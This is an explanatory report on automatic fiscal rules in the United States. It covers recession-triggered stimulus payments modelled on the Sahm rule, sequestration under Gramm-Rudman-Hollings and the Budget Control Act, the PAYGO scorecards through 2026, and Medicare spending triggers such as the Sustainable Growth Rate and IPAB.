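Sahm's explanation was that more people were looking for work. Suppose a country has a labour force of 100 million, of whom 4 million are unemployed. If a million newcomers arrive and half find jobs at once, unemployment rises from 4.0% to almost 4.5%, although employers have hired half a million more people. In July 2024 about 420,000 people entered the American labour force, Fortune reported on the day of the signal. The Economic Policy Institute's *Slowing job growth makes clear that the Fed has waited too long* (2024) also attributed most of that month's rise in unemployment to higher participation. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, told Fortune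 that Sahm had designed the rule for a fall in demand for labour, not for a rise in immigration.

Employers' demand for workers had also weakened, with only 114,000 new jobs in July, so nobody could be sure in August 2024 that the signal was false. Sahm said only that this time "really could be different". Under a law that tied payments to the signal, the government would have had to start paying before anyone knew whether the signal was right.

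Under her 2019 plan it would have cost about $200 billion. That is 0.7% of a GDP of about $28 trillion, the figure implied by CBO's estimate that the 2024 federal deficit was $1.8 trillion, or 6.4% of GDP. There would have been no second payment, because unemployment never came close to rising two points. The government would have borrowed the money to boost spending in an economy that was still growing. That is a large sum to spend by mistake, but much less than the stimulus Congress enacted in the last two recessions, which cost 11% and 23% of annual output.

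A payment law would also need a provision for missing data. Sahm's real-time series has no value for October 2025, when a federal shutdown stopped the household survey used to calculate the unemployment rate. The November reading was 0.43, close enough to the threshold that a missing month could have mattered. The indicator has since fallen, and the *Sahm Rule Recession Indicator*, which uses revised data, was 0.00 in September 2026.

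### Replaying the last two recessions

Dynan and Elmendorf, a former CBO director, asked what would have happened if an automatic payment had replaced the stimulus Congress passed during the Great Recession and the pandemic.

The proposed payment would go to households, like the cheques of 2020 and 2021. It would start when the unemployment rate had risen by half a point in three months. The money would go out two months after the month that met the test, to allow time to publish the data and arrange the payments. Each month, the government would pay out 1% of GDP, at an annual rate, for each percentage point by which unemployment exceeded its level before the rise. In 2025, that would have been about $300 billion a year per point. Since a one-point rise in unemployment usually goes with a 2% loss of output, the payments would make up for about half the loss. They would end once the rate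 fell below 5%.

This trigger would have fired only twice in the past 25 years, in 2008 and 2020. It would have stayed off in 2024 because unemployment rose too gradually. A rise of 0.1 percentage points every month would never set it off.

Dynan and Elmendorf simulated the economy by taking what actually happened, subtracting the estimated effect of the stimulus laws and adding the effect of the automatic payments. Following CBO, they assumed that each dollar paid to households normally raises output by 83 cents in total, and by less while people were avoiding shops and restaurants in the pandemic. They also assumed that extra demand does not affect inflation while the economy has spare capacity, but that once output passes its potential, inflation rises one-for-one with the first percentage point of excess and five-for-one after that.

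In the Great Recession, payments would have begun in July 2008, reached about 4% of GDP by the summer of 2009 and continued past mid-2015. They would have totalled $2.8 trillion, compared with the $1.3 trillion Congress provided. In the pandemic, they would have begun in May 2020, peaked above 10% of GDP in June and ended in March 2022. They would have totalled $1.9 trillion instead of $5.1 trillion. Over both recessions combined, the government would have spent about a quarter less.

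The table compares actual outcomes with the simulated ones, first under the main assumptions and then under three alternatives.

| | Actual | Main assumptions | Payments half as effective | Payments 1.5 times as effective | Inflation less sensitive to demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment, late 2010 | 9.5% | 9.0% | 9.7% | 8.4% | No change |
| Unemployment, late 2021 | 4.2% | 5.5% | 5.2% | 5.6% | 6.0% |
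| Core inflation, late 2021 | 4.9% | 3.5% | 4.5% | 2.4% | 4.4% |
| Core inflation, late 2022 | 5.2% | 3.3% | 4.7% | 1.7% | 4.5% |

The gain in the Great Recession is modest for the money. More than twice the spending lowers unemployment by about half a point, and the gain disappears if households spend much less of the payments than CBO assumes, which is plausible. Dynan and Elmendorf cite Valerie Ramey's study of several episodes, including the 2008 tax rebates, which concluded that temporary cash transfers probably gave the economy little or no stimulus. They still prefer CBO's figure because many studies of household spending data found that people did spend their cheques.

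The pandemic result depends on how sharply inflation rises when the economy runs short of capacity. Dynan and Elmendorf chose this slope so that the actual stimulus would explain about half of the excess inflation, so a smaller stimulus was bound to produce less inflation in their model. Their reasons included a Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco estimate that demand caused roughly half of the increase. With a flatter slope, the payments reduce inflation by only half a point in late 2021, while unemployment is 1.8 points higher than it actually was.

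The case for the rule is stronger with payments twice as large. In the pandemic, this version would have cost $3.3 trillion and reduced unemployment almost as fast as Congress did, with inflation no higher than under the smaller payments. Much more of the money would have gone out in 2020, when the economy had spare capacity, and much less in 2021. But over the two recessions together, it would have cost $7.7 trillion, a fifth more than Congress spent.

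In the pandemic, the stopping rule would also have ended payments too abruptly. Unemployment had been about 3.5% before the rise, so payments would still have been running at around 1.5% of GDP a year when the rate fell below 5% and they stopped. GAO recommends phasing benefits out gradually, because a sudden loss of income makes households cut spending.

### Rules and discretion

In both recessions, Congress acted before Dynan and Elmendorf's automatic payments would have begun, although speed is the usual argument for such payments. Congress passed a $124 billion stimulus in February 2008, five months before the automatic payments would have started in July. It passed three laws in March 2020, when the official data still looked normal but it was clear that much of the economy was about to close.

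Congress was worse at adjusting the amount later. Its main stimulus for the Great Recession came in February 2009, fourteen months after the recession began, and many economists think the support faded too early. In the pandemic, it passed its largest single package, almost $1.9 trillion, in March 2021, when the recovery was well under way. Christina and David Romer have pointed out that it also tied extra unemployment benefits to calendar dates rather than to the state of the economy. A formula that follows the unemployment rate would have avoided both errors without requiring a forecast.

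A law that acts automatically can only carry out measures that someone thought of in advance. In 2008 the government had to rescue mortgage markets and the financial system. In 2020 it needed public health spending, loans to keep small firms' workers on the payroll, and benefits for self-employed and gig workers, whom unemployment insurance did not cover. Cheques to all households would have done little for banks without funds or hospitals without equipment, and would have given laid-off waiters no more than office workers on full pay.

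Improvisation was expensive, however. The first programme for gig workers let applicants certify their own eligibility, which attracted organised fraud. GAO estimates that fraudsters took between $100 billion and $135 billion from unemployment insurance programmes during the pandemic. Congress also raised some workers' benefits well above their previous wages. With a programme designed in advance, agencies could have built the checks and payment systems before they needed them.

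Unemployment can also rise because the economy can produce less, for example after an energy shortage. Extra spending then raises prices as well as output, so policymakers may not want it. Dynan and Elmendorf cite an estimate by Olivier Blanchard that changes in demand account for 60% to 80% of the variation in unemployment over two years. Automatic payments could be the wrong response to the remaining 20% to 40%. They suggest that a trigger could also take account of inflation, but they did not test such a trigger.

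A country can combine the two approaches. Dynan and Elmendorf's smaller payment fills only half of the gap in output, so Congress could add measures suited to the particular crisis. Congress might add too much, because legislators want voters to see them act and get little credit for a payment that an earlier Congress arranged. Governments can also undo a stabilizer's effect by raising taxes or cutting other spending while it operates. Maravalle and Rawdanowicz found tentative evidence that governments worried about debt have done this.

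## Automatic US budget cuts, 1985 to the present

In 1985, 1987, 2010 and 2011, Congress raised the federal borrowing limit and, in the same act, threatened itself with automatic spending cuts, called sequestration, if it did not control the deficit. Phil Gramm, who co-wrote the first of these laws, testified in 2011 that "it was never the objective of Gramm-Rudman to trigger the sequester".

### The targets of 1985

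*Statutory Budget Controls in Effect Between 1985 and 2002* (Lynch 2011), a Congressional Research Service (CRS) history, explains how the first law worked. The deficit had reached $212 billion, or 5.1% of GDP, in fiscal 1985. (Fiscal years run from October to September and take the name of the year in which they end.) The Balanced Budget and Emergency Deficit Control Act, called Gramm-Rudman-Hollings after its three Senate sponsors, set a maximum deficit for each year, falling from $171.9 billion in 1986 to zero in 1991. Congress and the President could choose any mix of taxes and spending cuts to meet these limits.

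Each August, the President's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) forecast the deficit for the year about to begin. From fiscal 1987, a forecast less than $10 billion above the target had no consequences. If the forecast was higher, the President had to cut the whole excess over the target, half from defence and half from other spending. Every unprotected programme within each half lost the same percentage.

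Because of the $10 billion margin, a small change in the forecast could prevent billions of dollars in cuts. With a deficit target of $144 billion, a forecast of $153 billion led to no cuts, while a forecast of $155 billion led to cuts of $11 billion.

Congress exempted Social Security, Medicaid, veterans' pensions, food stamps and several other programmes. It capped the Medicare cut at 1% in the first year and 2% after that. The remaining programmes, some of which Congress had already cut through ordinary legislation, therefore faced larger cuts. Lynch also reports the argument that supporters of an exempt programme had less reason to negotiate, because they had little to lose if the talks failed.

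The targets also worked against the automatic stabilizers. By the OECD average given in the previous section, a 2% shortfall in output would have added nearly $50 billion to the 1987 US deficit, and the law would have required the government to cut that much more spending during a downturn. Congress could suspend the targets after two quarters of very low growth, or if forecasters expected output to shrink for two quarters. But it had to pass a joint resolution to do so, and a suspension did not stop cuts that had already taken effect.

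### *Bowsher v. Synar* and the repair of 1987

Under the original act, OMB and CBO sent their forecasts to the Comptroller General, the head of Congress's audit office. He decided the final figures, and the President had to order exactly the cuts the Comptroller General specified. The Supreme Court struck down this arrangement in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), seven months after the act became law. The majority held that the Comptroller General could not take part in carrying out the law because Congress can remove him by joint resolution.

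The Supreme Court voted seven to two against the arrangement, but the seven justices disagreed about why. Justices Stevens and Marshall objected that Congress had let its own agent make national policy, which the Constitution requires Congress to do by passing a bill in both houses and sending it to the President. Justice White dissented because he saw little practical danger in a removal power that Congress had never used. Justice Blackmun also dissented, and would have struck down the old removal power, if necessary, to keep the new budget law.

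Congress had expected a challenge and wrote a fallback into the act. A joint committee would put the cuts into a resolution for both chambers to pass, so the cuts would no longer be automatic. Congress used the fallback in 1986 to reaffirm the first round of cuts, worth $11.7 billion. GAO's *The Supreme Court's Ruling in Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) urged Congress to think carefully before changing the audit office's relationship with Congress and the President.

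In 1987 Congress gave the calculation to the director of OMB instead. This satisfied the Constitution, but a member of the administration now decided whether the administration's own budget would trigger cuts. Congress tried to limit the director's discretion by requiring him to use CBO's technical assumptions and to explain any differences between OMB's report and CBO's. The same act raised the deficit target for 1988 from $108 billion to $144 billion and postponed the deadline for balancing the budget from 1991 to 1993.

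The table compares the targets with the actual deficits in the government's historical budget tables, in billions of dollars.

| Fiscal year | Target set in 1985 | Target set in 1987 | Actual deficit | Automatic cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 171.9 | – | 221 | 11.7, took effect |
| 1987 | 144 | – | 150 | None |
| 1988 | 108 | 144 | 155 | 23 ordered, then replaced by a budget deal |
| 1989 | 72 | 136 | 153 | None |
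| 1990 | 36 | 100 | 221 | About 16 ordered, then reduced |
| 1991 | 0 | 64 | 269 | 83.4 due, then replaced by a new law |

The deficit exceeded the target in every year, even after Congress raised the targets. It came closest to the target in 1987, when the 1986 tax reform brought in unusually high revenue for one year.

### Meeting the target on paper

The law based cuts on the forecast deficit and required no correction if the forecast proved wrong. The 1989 deficit was about $7 billion above the threshold for cuts, but the administration had forecast a lower figure and ordered none. For 1990 it ordered cuts of about $16 billion, which implied a forecast deficit of about $116 billion. The actual deficit was $105 billion higher. Much of the error came from the cost of closing failed savings and loans, a type of mortgage lender, and from a recession that began in the summer of 1990. Still,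 an administration that wanted to avoid cuts had a reason to assume fast growth and low interest rates, and members of Congress who wanted the same had little reason to object.

Because each test covered a single year, delaying a payment by one day could count as a saving, even though the government still owed the same amount. In 1986 Congress changed military payday from the last day of the month to the first day of the next. This moved a payroll of $2 billion to $3 billion from September 1987 into October, and so into fiscal 1988.

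Selling assets worked in a similar way. The sale of the freight railway Conrail in 1987 raised more than $1.6 billion and reduced that year's deficit, but the government gave up its share of the railway's future profits. To show the same improvement the next year, it had to sell something else.

The date of the test also mattered. Lynch describes the measurement as a "snapshot" taken in August. The October update added the effects of any new laws but kept the August economic forecast. After that update, extra spending in the year that had just begun could not lead to further cuts.

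Congress used this in August 1989, when it provided $50 billion to close failed savings and loans. The Treasury paid almost $19 billion before fiscal 1989 ended on September 30, long after the test for that year. A corporation created for the purpose borrowed another $30 billion outside the budget. If the whole $50 billion had counted towards the 1990 deficit, it would have been five times the permitted margin. In 1987, Congress had barred itself from counting a shift of costs between years as a saving.

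### Why the cuts due in 1990 led to a new law

The deficit target for 1991 was $64 billion, but in October 1990 OMB forecast $147.3 billion. To eliminate the excess, the President would have had to cut defence programmes by 34.7% and other unprotected programmes by 31.6%. Those percentages imply that only about $250 billion of the roughly $1.3 trillion budget was open to cuts. The government was also sending troops to the Persian Gulf after Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, so few people in either party wanted to cut a third of the defence budget.

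President George H.W. Bush and congressional leaders negotiated a plan to reduce deficits by $500 billion over five years. It included tax increases, which Bush had promised in his campaign not to accept. The resulting law contained the Budget Enforcement Act of 1990, which changed what would trigger automatic cuts.

The new law triggered cuts only if Congress passed laws that broke one of two rules, whereas under the old law a weakening economy could trigger them even if Congress did nothing. The first rule set yearly caps on discretionary spending, which Congress approves each year for purposes such as defence and federal agencies. If a category of spending exceeded its cap, the cuts fell on that category. The second rule, called pay-as-you-go or PAYGO, required that new laws on taxes and direct spending, taken together, not increase the deficit. Direct spending includes benefits such as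 Medicare that continue without an annual vote.

The deficit targets remained, but OMB adjusted them for changes in the economy, so a recession would no longer force the government to cut spending. Congress left the adjustment for 1994 and 1995 up to the President (Budget Counsel, 2017). The tradeoff was that the law did nothing about programmes whose cost was already rising under existing rules.

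Both rules exempted emergency spending, and Congress came to apply the exemption loosely. For fiscal 2000 it designated about $4.5 billion for the national census as emergency spending, although the Constitution has required a census every ten years since 1790. CRS calculated in *Sequestration Procedures Under the 1985 Balanced Budget Act* (2001) that automatic cuts would have taken $6.8 billion from discretionary spending for 2000 and $10.5 billion from direct spending for 2001, but Congress prevented both. In December 2002 Congress ended the system by setting all the PAYGO balances to zero.

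### The Budget Control Act of 2011

In the summer of 2011 the government was about to reach its borrowing limit, and House Republicans refused to raise the limit without spending cuts at least as large as the increase. The Budget Control Act, signed on August 2, set ten years of caps on discretionary spending. It also created a joint committee of twelve members, split equally between the parties and between the chambers, to find at least $1.5 trillion of further savings over ten years. Congress would vote on the committee's plan without amendments or a Senate filibuster. If Congress did not enact at least $1.2 trillion of savings by January 15, 2012, automatic cuts starting in January 2013 would make up the shortfall.

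This condition was harder to manipulate than a forecast of the whole deficit because it depended on whether Congress had passed a law. The act also fixed the calculation by assuming that 18% of the $1.2 trillion would come from lower interest payments, which left $984 billion to cut over nine years, or $109.3 billion a year. The cuts were split equally between defence, to worry Republicans, and other programmes, to worry Democrats. Congress again exempted Social Security and Medicaid, and capped the cut in Medicare payments at 2%.

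The committee announced on November 21, 2011, that it had failed. Republicans would not accept the tax increases that Democrats wanted in return for cuts to benefits. The automatic cuts were also more than a year away, with a presidential election in between, so each side could hope to be in a stronger position before they began.

In January 2013 Congress postponed the cuts by two months and reduced them by $24 billion. When it did nothing further, President Obama ordered the remaining $85.3 billion in cuts on March 1. Most defence accounts lost 7.8% and most other discretionary programmes lost 5.0%. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Origins of the Sequester* counts these as the first significant cuts since 1986.

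The aviation agency sent air traffic controllers home without pay in April, delaying flights across the country. Within a week, Congress allowed the agency to use up to $253 million in other funds for salaries. Cuts to programmes whose users had less influence, such as preschool for poor children, stayed in place for the rest of the year.

From fiscal 2014 the law was supposed to lower the caps on discretionary spending automatically. Congress instead raised them for every year, in four two-year deals.

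| Law | Fiscal years | Total increase in the caps |
|---|---|---|
| Bipartisan Budget Act of 2013 | 2014–2015 | $63 billion |
| Bipartisan Budget Act of 2015 | 2016–2017 | $80 billion |
| Bipartisan Budget Act of 2018 | 2018–2019 | $296 billion |
| Bipartisan Budget Act of 2019 | 2020–2021 | About $320 billion |

From 2018 the caps were higher than the 2011 caps had been before any automatic reduction. Each deal raised the caps for both defence and other programmes. Congress had split the cuts evenly between the two so that both parties would fear them, but this also made them easy to cancel, because each party could offer the other relief.

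Congress repeatedly extended the cuts to Medicare and other direct spending past their original end date of 2021, because it could count each extension as a saving to offset the cost of another law. It did suspend the Medicare cut for almost two years during the pandemic. According to Legis1, the cuts now continue through fiscal 2033.

### How the Pay-As-You-Go scorecards work

Congress brought back the 1990 PAYGO rule in the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act of 2010, a year before the Budget Control Act. The 2010 act has no expiry date (CRS, 2010) and is still in force.

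OMB keeps two running totals, or scorecards, of how much new tax and direct-spending laws are expected to add to the deficit, one over five years and the other over ten. CRS's *Budgetary Effects Excluded or Eliminated from the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Scorecards* (2026) gives an example in which one session's laws add $10 billion to deficits over five years and $40 billion over ten. OMB enters the yearly average, so the five-year scorecard shows a cost of $2 billion in each year and the ten-year scorecard shows $4 billion. If either scorecard shows a net cost for the coming year when the session ends, the President must order cuts to direct spending large enough to cover the larger figure, which is $4 billion in this example.

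Averaging prevents some of the tricks of the 1980s. Moving a $3 billion payday by one day does not change the average if both dates are in the same five years. Moving it past the end of the ten-year period could still lower the measured cost, but according to an explanation of the bill in the Congressional Record (2010), OMB does not count such shifts.

Congress instead avoided the cuts by changing what OMB entered on the scorecards. No President has ordered cuts under this act. The table shows, in trillions of dollars, how much Congress kept off the scorecards or removed from them, based on CRS figures for 2010 to 2025. The two columns cover many of the same laws over different periods, so adding them would count costs twice.

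| Method | Five-year scorecard | Ten-year scorecard |
|---|---|---|
| Exemptions in the 2010 act, including emergencies | 2.48 | 2.40 |
| Exemptions written into later laws | 4.70 | 7.83 |
| Laws that set the scorecards to zero | 4.88 | 6.85 |
| Total | 12.07 | 17.07 |

The largest exemption was for the tax law of January 2013, which made most of President George W. Bush's tax cuts permanent and increased projected deficits by $3.9 trillion over ten years. Other exemptions covered the tax cuts of 2017 and the main pandemic relief act of 2020.

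Congress can also postpone the cuts. The American Rescue Plan, the pandemic relief package of March 2021, added about $2 trillion to the ten-year deficit, according to *Congress to Wipe $3.4 Trillion from PAYGO Scorecard*, an analysis by CRFB, a group that campaigns for lower deficits. CRS (2026) reports that in December 2021 Congress postponed the costs due in 2022 until 2023. A year later, it postponed the costs for 2023 and 2024 until 2025, and in December 2024 it set both scorecards to zero.

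### The tax law of 2025 and the position in late 2026

The tax and spending law of July 2025, called the One Big Beautiful Bill Act or the Working Families Tax Cut Act, led to the largest cancellation so far. According to OMB's *2025 Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act Annual Report* (2026), laws passed that year added an average of $529 billion a year to the five-year scorecard and $444 billion a year to the ten-year one.

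The President could not have cut $529 billion, because the act exempts so much spending. CBO (2025) expected the required cuts to far exceed the money available to cut. CRFB's *OMB Confirms Congressional Punt on PAYGO* estimated that the government could have cut at most about $200 billion. The act limits cuts in Medicare payments to 4%, which CBO estimated would be $45 billion in 2026, according to House Budget Committee Democrats (2025). Programmes with neither an exemption nor a limit, including some farm subsidies, would have lost all their funding.

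Republicans had passed the law through reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate but excludes provisions unrelated to the budget. CRS's *Statutory PAYGO and Budget Reconciliation Legislation* explains that a clause keeping the law off the scorecards could have broken this restriction. Republicans therefore needed a separate bill and 60 votes in the Senate. They got the votes in November, when a section of the funding law that ended the government shutdown set both scorecards to zero. Romina Boccia of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, said in the Washington Examiner's *Congress used government funding bill to ‘erase’ $3.4 trillion in deficits* that the section had nothing to do with funding the government and was there to get the 60 votes.

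The administration also disputed how the law's cost was measured. PAYGO compares a new law with what would happen if existing tax cuts expired on schedule, as those of 2017 were about to do. OMB argued for a comparison in which those tax cuts continued, and reported that on this basis the law would save $1.4 trillion. It still used the method PAYGO required for the official balances, but a future Congress could change that method, and there would then be no recorded cost to cancel.

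OMB's *Statutory Estimates of Pay-As-You-Go Legislation* (2026), published in June, showed scorecard balances of zero and listed only a veterans' training law from January. President Trump signed the Secure America Act, which pays for immigration enforcement, on June 10, according to the White House's *S. 2 Signed into Law* (2026). CBO's *Estimated Budgetary Effects of Amendment 5453 to S. 2* (2026) projects that a version of the bill from a week earlier would add $69.5 billion to direct spending. If OMB enters that amount in the usual way, the five-year scorecard will show a cost of about $13.9 billion a year. The President would then have to order cuts of that size after the session ends, unless Congress exempts the law or clears the balance.

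Congress has an opportunity to do so, because government funding runs out on December 11 under the stopgap law described in GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) expects either a large year-end package or another temporary extension, and Congress could add a PAYGO clause to either. The cuts to direct spending under the Budget Control Act continue, and OMB notes that clearing the PAYGO scorecards did not affect the order for 2026.

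### Evidence that the threats reduced deficits

Mitchell's *Save the Gramm-Rudman Sequester*, written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argued in April 1990 that the first law was working. It reported that federal spending had grown by 1.4% a year after inflation since 1985, compared with 4% a year in the first half of the decade, and that the deficit had fallen from $212 billion to an estimated $123.8 billion. That estimate turned out to be almost $100 billion too low. Spending growth did slow, but the law was responsible for only part of the slowdown, because the large military build-up of the early 1980s was ending anyway.

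The threat had a clearer effect on two negotiations. In late 1987, after a stock market crash, Reagan and Congress replaced $23 billion of automatic cuts with a two-year deal worth about $76 billion. In 1990 the prospect of cutting programmes by a third helped produce the $500 billion plan. Both deals went further than the cuts they replaced, as the law's sponsors had intended. The deficit still rose until 1992 because of the recession and the savings and loan rescue. It then fell every year and became a surplus in 1998, though the 1993 tax increases and a long economic boom also contributed.

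The 2013 cuts reduced spending. Discretionary spending fell from about $1.35 trillion in 2011 to $1.17 trillion in 2015, before adjusting for inflation. The caps and automatic cuts account for part of this drop. Much of the rest came from the end of the 2009 stimulus and the withdrawal from Iraq and Afghanistan. The 2013 cuts came at a poor time, with unemployment still above 7%. CBO estimated that they would leave the country with about 750,000 fewer jobs by the end of that year.

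Legislators can cancel a penalty instead of making a deal, so a harsher penalty does not always make a deal more likely. The cuts of 2013 were small enough for both parties to accept, so they took effect. Those due after the 2025 tax law would have eliminated whole programmes, and enough senators from both parties voted for the bill that cancelled them. The cuts threatened in 1990 led to a deal partly because Bush and the Democratic leaders in Congress all wanted a lower deficit and disagreed mainly about how to get it.

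PAYGO may have restrained smaller bills. When Congress first cleared the scorecards, in 2018, the laws it had left on the ten-year one since 2010 had reduced projected deficits by a net $55 billion, according to CRS. Some of that saving came from a few large laws, such as the health reform of 2010, and both chambers have their own rules that require sponsors to offset new costs. But the sponsor of a minor bill has a reason to offset its cost because she rarely has the votes for a special exemption, unlike the sponsors of the tax cuts and relief packages that added trillions to the deficit.

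## Medicare spending triggers and their repeal

The automatic budget cuts largely spared Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for Americans aged 65 and over and for some disabled people. Congress instead created three separate triggers to slow the growth of Medicare spending. A 1997 law required cuts to doctors' fees when spending exceeded a target, but Congress overrode them 17 times. A 2003 law required the President to propose a remedy when Medicare relied too heavily on general taxation, but only one President did. A 2010 law gave an independent board the power to cut payments, but Congress repealed it before the board had any members.

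### The Sustainable Growth Rate

Medicare pays doctors a set fee for each of more than 7,000 services but does not limit how many services they provide. In the early 1990s Congress set yearly spending targets, but doctors usually exceeded them with little consequence. In 1997 Congress replaced these targets with the Sustainable Growth Rate (SGR), a formula that adjusted fees every year. The Congressional Research Service's *Medicare Physician Payment Updates and the Sustainable Growth Rate (SGR) System* explains how the formula worked.

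Officials set a target for Medicare's total spending on doctors since April 1996. Each year they raised the target to allow for changes in fees, the number of patients, economic growth per person and new laws, then compared it with what Medicare had actually spent. If the two were equal, fees rose in line with doctors' costs. If Medicare had spent more than the target, fees rose by less or fell, so that spending would return to the target over several years. This adjustment could add up to 3 percentage points to the yearly change in fees or subtract up to 7. With costs rising by 2% or 3% a year, fees could fall by at most about 5%.

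In 2000 and 2001 the economy was strong, and the formula raised fees more than twice as fast as costs rose. Then economic growth slowed while spending on doctors sped up, and in 2002 the formula cut fees by 4.8%. As with the deficit targets of 1985, a weak economy helped trigger the cut. In 2003 Congress switched the formula to a ten-year average of economic growth.

The indicator also included drugs that doctors administer but whose prices they do not control. Officials removed these drugs from the calculation in 2010. By the new measure, total spending first exceeded the target in early 2005, three years after the cut.

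Doctors objected that the formula penalised them for one another's behaviour. A doctor who ordered fewer unnecessary scans lost income at once and barely affected total national spending, while one who ordered more was paid for each scan and shared the later cut with every other doctor. The cut was also the same for every specialty, although the use of scans was growing fastest and patients already had more trouble finding a new primary care doctor than a new specialist.

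### How the postponed cuts accumulated

The table compares the change in fees required by the formula with what Congress allowed.

| Year | Change under the formula | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | -4.8% | -4.8% |
| 2003 | -4.4% | +1.4% |
| 2004 | -4.5% | +1.5% |
| 2005 | -3.3% | +1.5% |
| 2006 | -4.4% | +0.2% |
| 2007 | -5.0% | 0% |
| 2008 (first half) | -10.1% | +0.5% |
| 2010 (January to May) | -21.3% | 0% |
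| 2012 | -27.4% | 0% |
| 2013 | -26.5% | 0% |
| 2014 (January to March) | -20.1% | +0.5% |

Until 2007, the limit on the adjustment kept each cut to 5% or less. The cuts then grew because Congress, in late 2006, began adding a clause to its overrides that made officials calculate the next change as if the override had never happened. They started from the lower fee the formula had set, not the fee doctors were receiving.

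Suppose a doctor receives $100 for a service and the formula requires a 5% cut every year. In the first year the fee should drop to $95, but Congress keeps it at $100. In the second year officials take 5% off $95, which gives $90.25, so the doctor faces a 9.75% cut. If Congress continues to hold the fee at $100, by the fourth year the fee under the formula is $81.45 and the pending cut is 18.5%.

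The clause made each override look cheap, because CBO had to assume that fees would drop again as soon as the override expired. Congress could therefore fund a one-year freeze every year more easily than a ten-year freeze all at once. In July 2012, CBO estimated that freezing fees for one year would cost $18.5 billion over ten years, while freezing them for all ten years would cost about $273 billion.

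The short overrides caused the same trouble as the short extensions of emergency unemployment benefits. In 2010 Congress missed the deadline three times, and in late June it had to raise fees retroactively to June 1.

Repeal became easier when spending on doctors grew more slowly than expected. By February 2013 CBO had halved its estimate of the cost of a ten-year freeze, to $138 billion. The last override expired at the end of March 2015, and a 21% cut was formally in force when Congress passed the repeal, according to CRFB's *Doc Fix*. The House had passed the bill at an estimated cost of $141 billion, with an exemption from the Pay-As-You-Go rule.

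### Whether the postponed cuts saved money

One defence of the SGR is that Congress usually paid for its overrides by cutting something else. CRFB put the savings linked to the temporary delays at $165 billion.

Suppose Medicare would pay doctors $100 billion next year at current fees and $80 billion after the formula's cut. Congress keeps the current fees and cuts hospital payments by $20 billion to offset the cost. Medicare spending is then the same as if the formula's cut had taken effect, but $20 billion lower than if the formula had never existed, assuming Congress would not have cut the hospital payments anyway.

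Heritage Action's *Doc Fix* (2013), from a conservative campaign group opposed to higher spending, concedes that Congress had usually paid for overrides in full with legitimate savings elsewhere in Medicare. In November 2010, for example, Congress covered the cost of a one-month override by paying less when a patient had several therapy treatments on the same day. That cut continued after the month ended.

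Other savings came partly from moving money between years. Congress paid for the June 2010 override, which cost $6.3 billion, partly by letting companies spread their pension contributions over a longer period. This raised the companies' taxable income at first, but they still owed the contributions, which would reduce their taxes later. To help pay for the December 2013 override, which cost $7.3 billion, Congress moved about $2.1 billion of automatic spending cuts from 2024 to 2023, the last year in the official estimate (CRFB 2014). This improved the ten-year total but worsened the eleventh year by the same amount.

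The $165 billion is therefore better read as an upper limit. It also depends on what Congress would have done without the SGR, since it might have used some of the same savings to reduce the deficit or pay for other programmes. When Congress repealed the formula, it did not offset the full cost, and CRFB reported that the repeal bill would add $500 billion to long-term debt.

### The 45% funding warning

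Payroll taxes pay for most of Medicare's hospital insurance. Its coverage of doctors' services and prescription drugs relies mainly on general revenue, and premiums pay about a quarter of the cost. In the 2003 act that created the drug benefit, Congress also set up a warning about Medicare's use of general revenue. The Congressional Research Service's *Medicare Trigger* (2022) describes the procedure.

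Each year Medicare's trustees project whether general revenue will cover more than 45% of the programme's spending in the current year or any of the next six. If they project this in two consecutive reports, they issue a funding warning. The President must then send Congress a proposal within 15 days of submitting the next budget, and both chambers have expedited rules for considering it. But Congress does not have to pass anything, and senators can still filibuster the bill.

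The trustees issued the first warning in April 2007. When President George W. Bush signed the 2003 act, he had objected that the Constitution lets a President recommend only measures he considers "necessary and expedient". He still sent a proposal in February 2008. The House suspended its expedited rules in July for the rest of that Congress, and again in January 2009 for the next one. It could do this by a simple majority because each chamber controls its own procedure.

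The Obama administration treated the duty to send a proposal as advisory. By April 2022 the trustees had issued 11 warnings, but no President had sent another proposal and Congress had passed no law in response. The Congressional Research Service doubts the constitutional objection to this duty, since the President can choose what to propose, and no court has accepted the executive branch's view in full. Still, there was no automatic consequence if a President ignored a warning.

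The threshold was also a poor guide to what Congress should do. In 2012 Medicare was expected to spend $585 billion, with general revenue paying for 50.5%. To lower this share to 45%, Congress could have raised payroll taxes or premiums by $32.5 billion, cut spending on hospital insurance by $59 billion, or cut spending on doctors and outpatient care by $108.2 billion. The last figure is the largest because premiums fall along with spending on doctors. Yet neither higher payroll taxes nor cuts to hospital insurance would have reduced the use of general revenue, because payroll taxes already paid for most hospital care.

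Supporters saw the 45% limit as an early warning of pressure on the federal budget. CBPP (2008), a left-leaning think tank, objected that it ruled out some ways of financing Medicare. For example, if Congress raised income taxes to pay for the programme, the money would count as general revenue and so would not help to meet the limit. Moving treatment from hospitals to outpatient clinics could also increase the share paid from general revenue, even if it made care cheaper. A bulletin from the Senate Budget Committee (2008) questioned whether the 45% limit meant anything.

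### The Independent Payment Advisory Board

President Obama's 2010 health reform, the Affordable Care Act, created a much stronger trigger. The United States Code's *Independent Payment Advisory Board* (2011) sets out a yearly procedure for a board of 15 experts appointed by the President and confirmed by the Senate.

By April 30 each year, starting in 2013, Medicare's chief actuary had to compare the expected growth in spending per patient with a target. Both figures were five-year averages. Through 2017, the target was halfway between general inflation and medical inflation. From 2018, it was the growth of GDP per person plus one percentage point. If expected growth exceeded the target, the board had to propose cuts equal to the excess, up to a limit that rose from 0.5% of Medicare spending for 2015 to 1.5% from 2018 on. With expected growth of 5% and a target of 4.2%, the board would have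 had to save 0.8% of Medicare spending.

Congress did not expect its earlier trigger, the SGR, to work, so it told the actuary to assume that a freeze would replace any pending SGR cut. Otherwise, the forecast would have included savings that Congress was likely to cancel.

The board had until January 15 of the following year to submit its proposal. If it missed that deadline, even for lack of members, the Secretary of Health and Human Services had to write one by January 25. The Secretary then had to start carrying out the proposal on August 15 unless Congress passed a law to replace it. New fees would have begun in October or January, 17 to 20 months after the actuary's finding. This lag was long, but the actuary was forecasting spending two years ahead.

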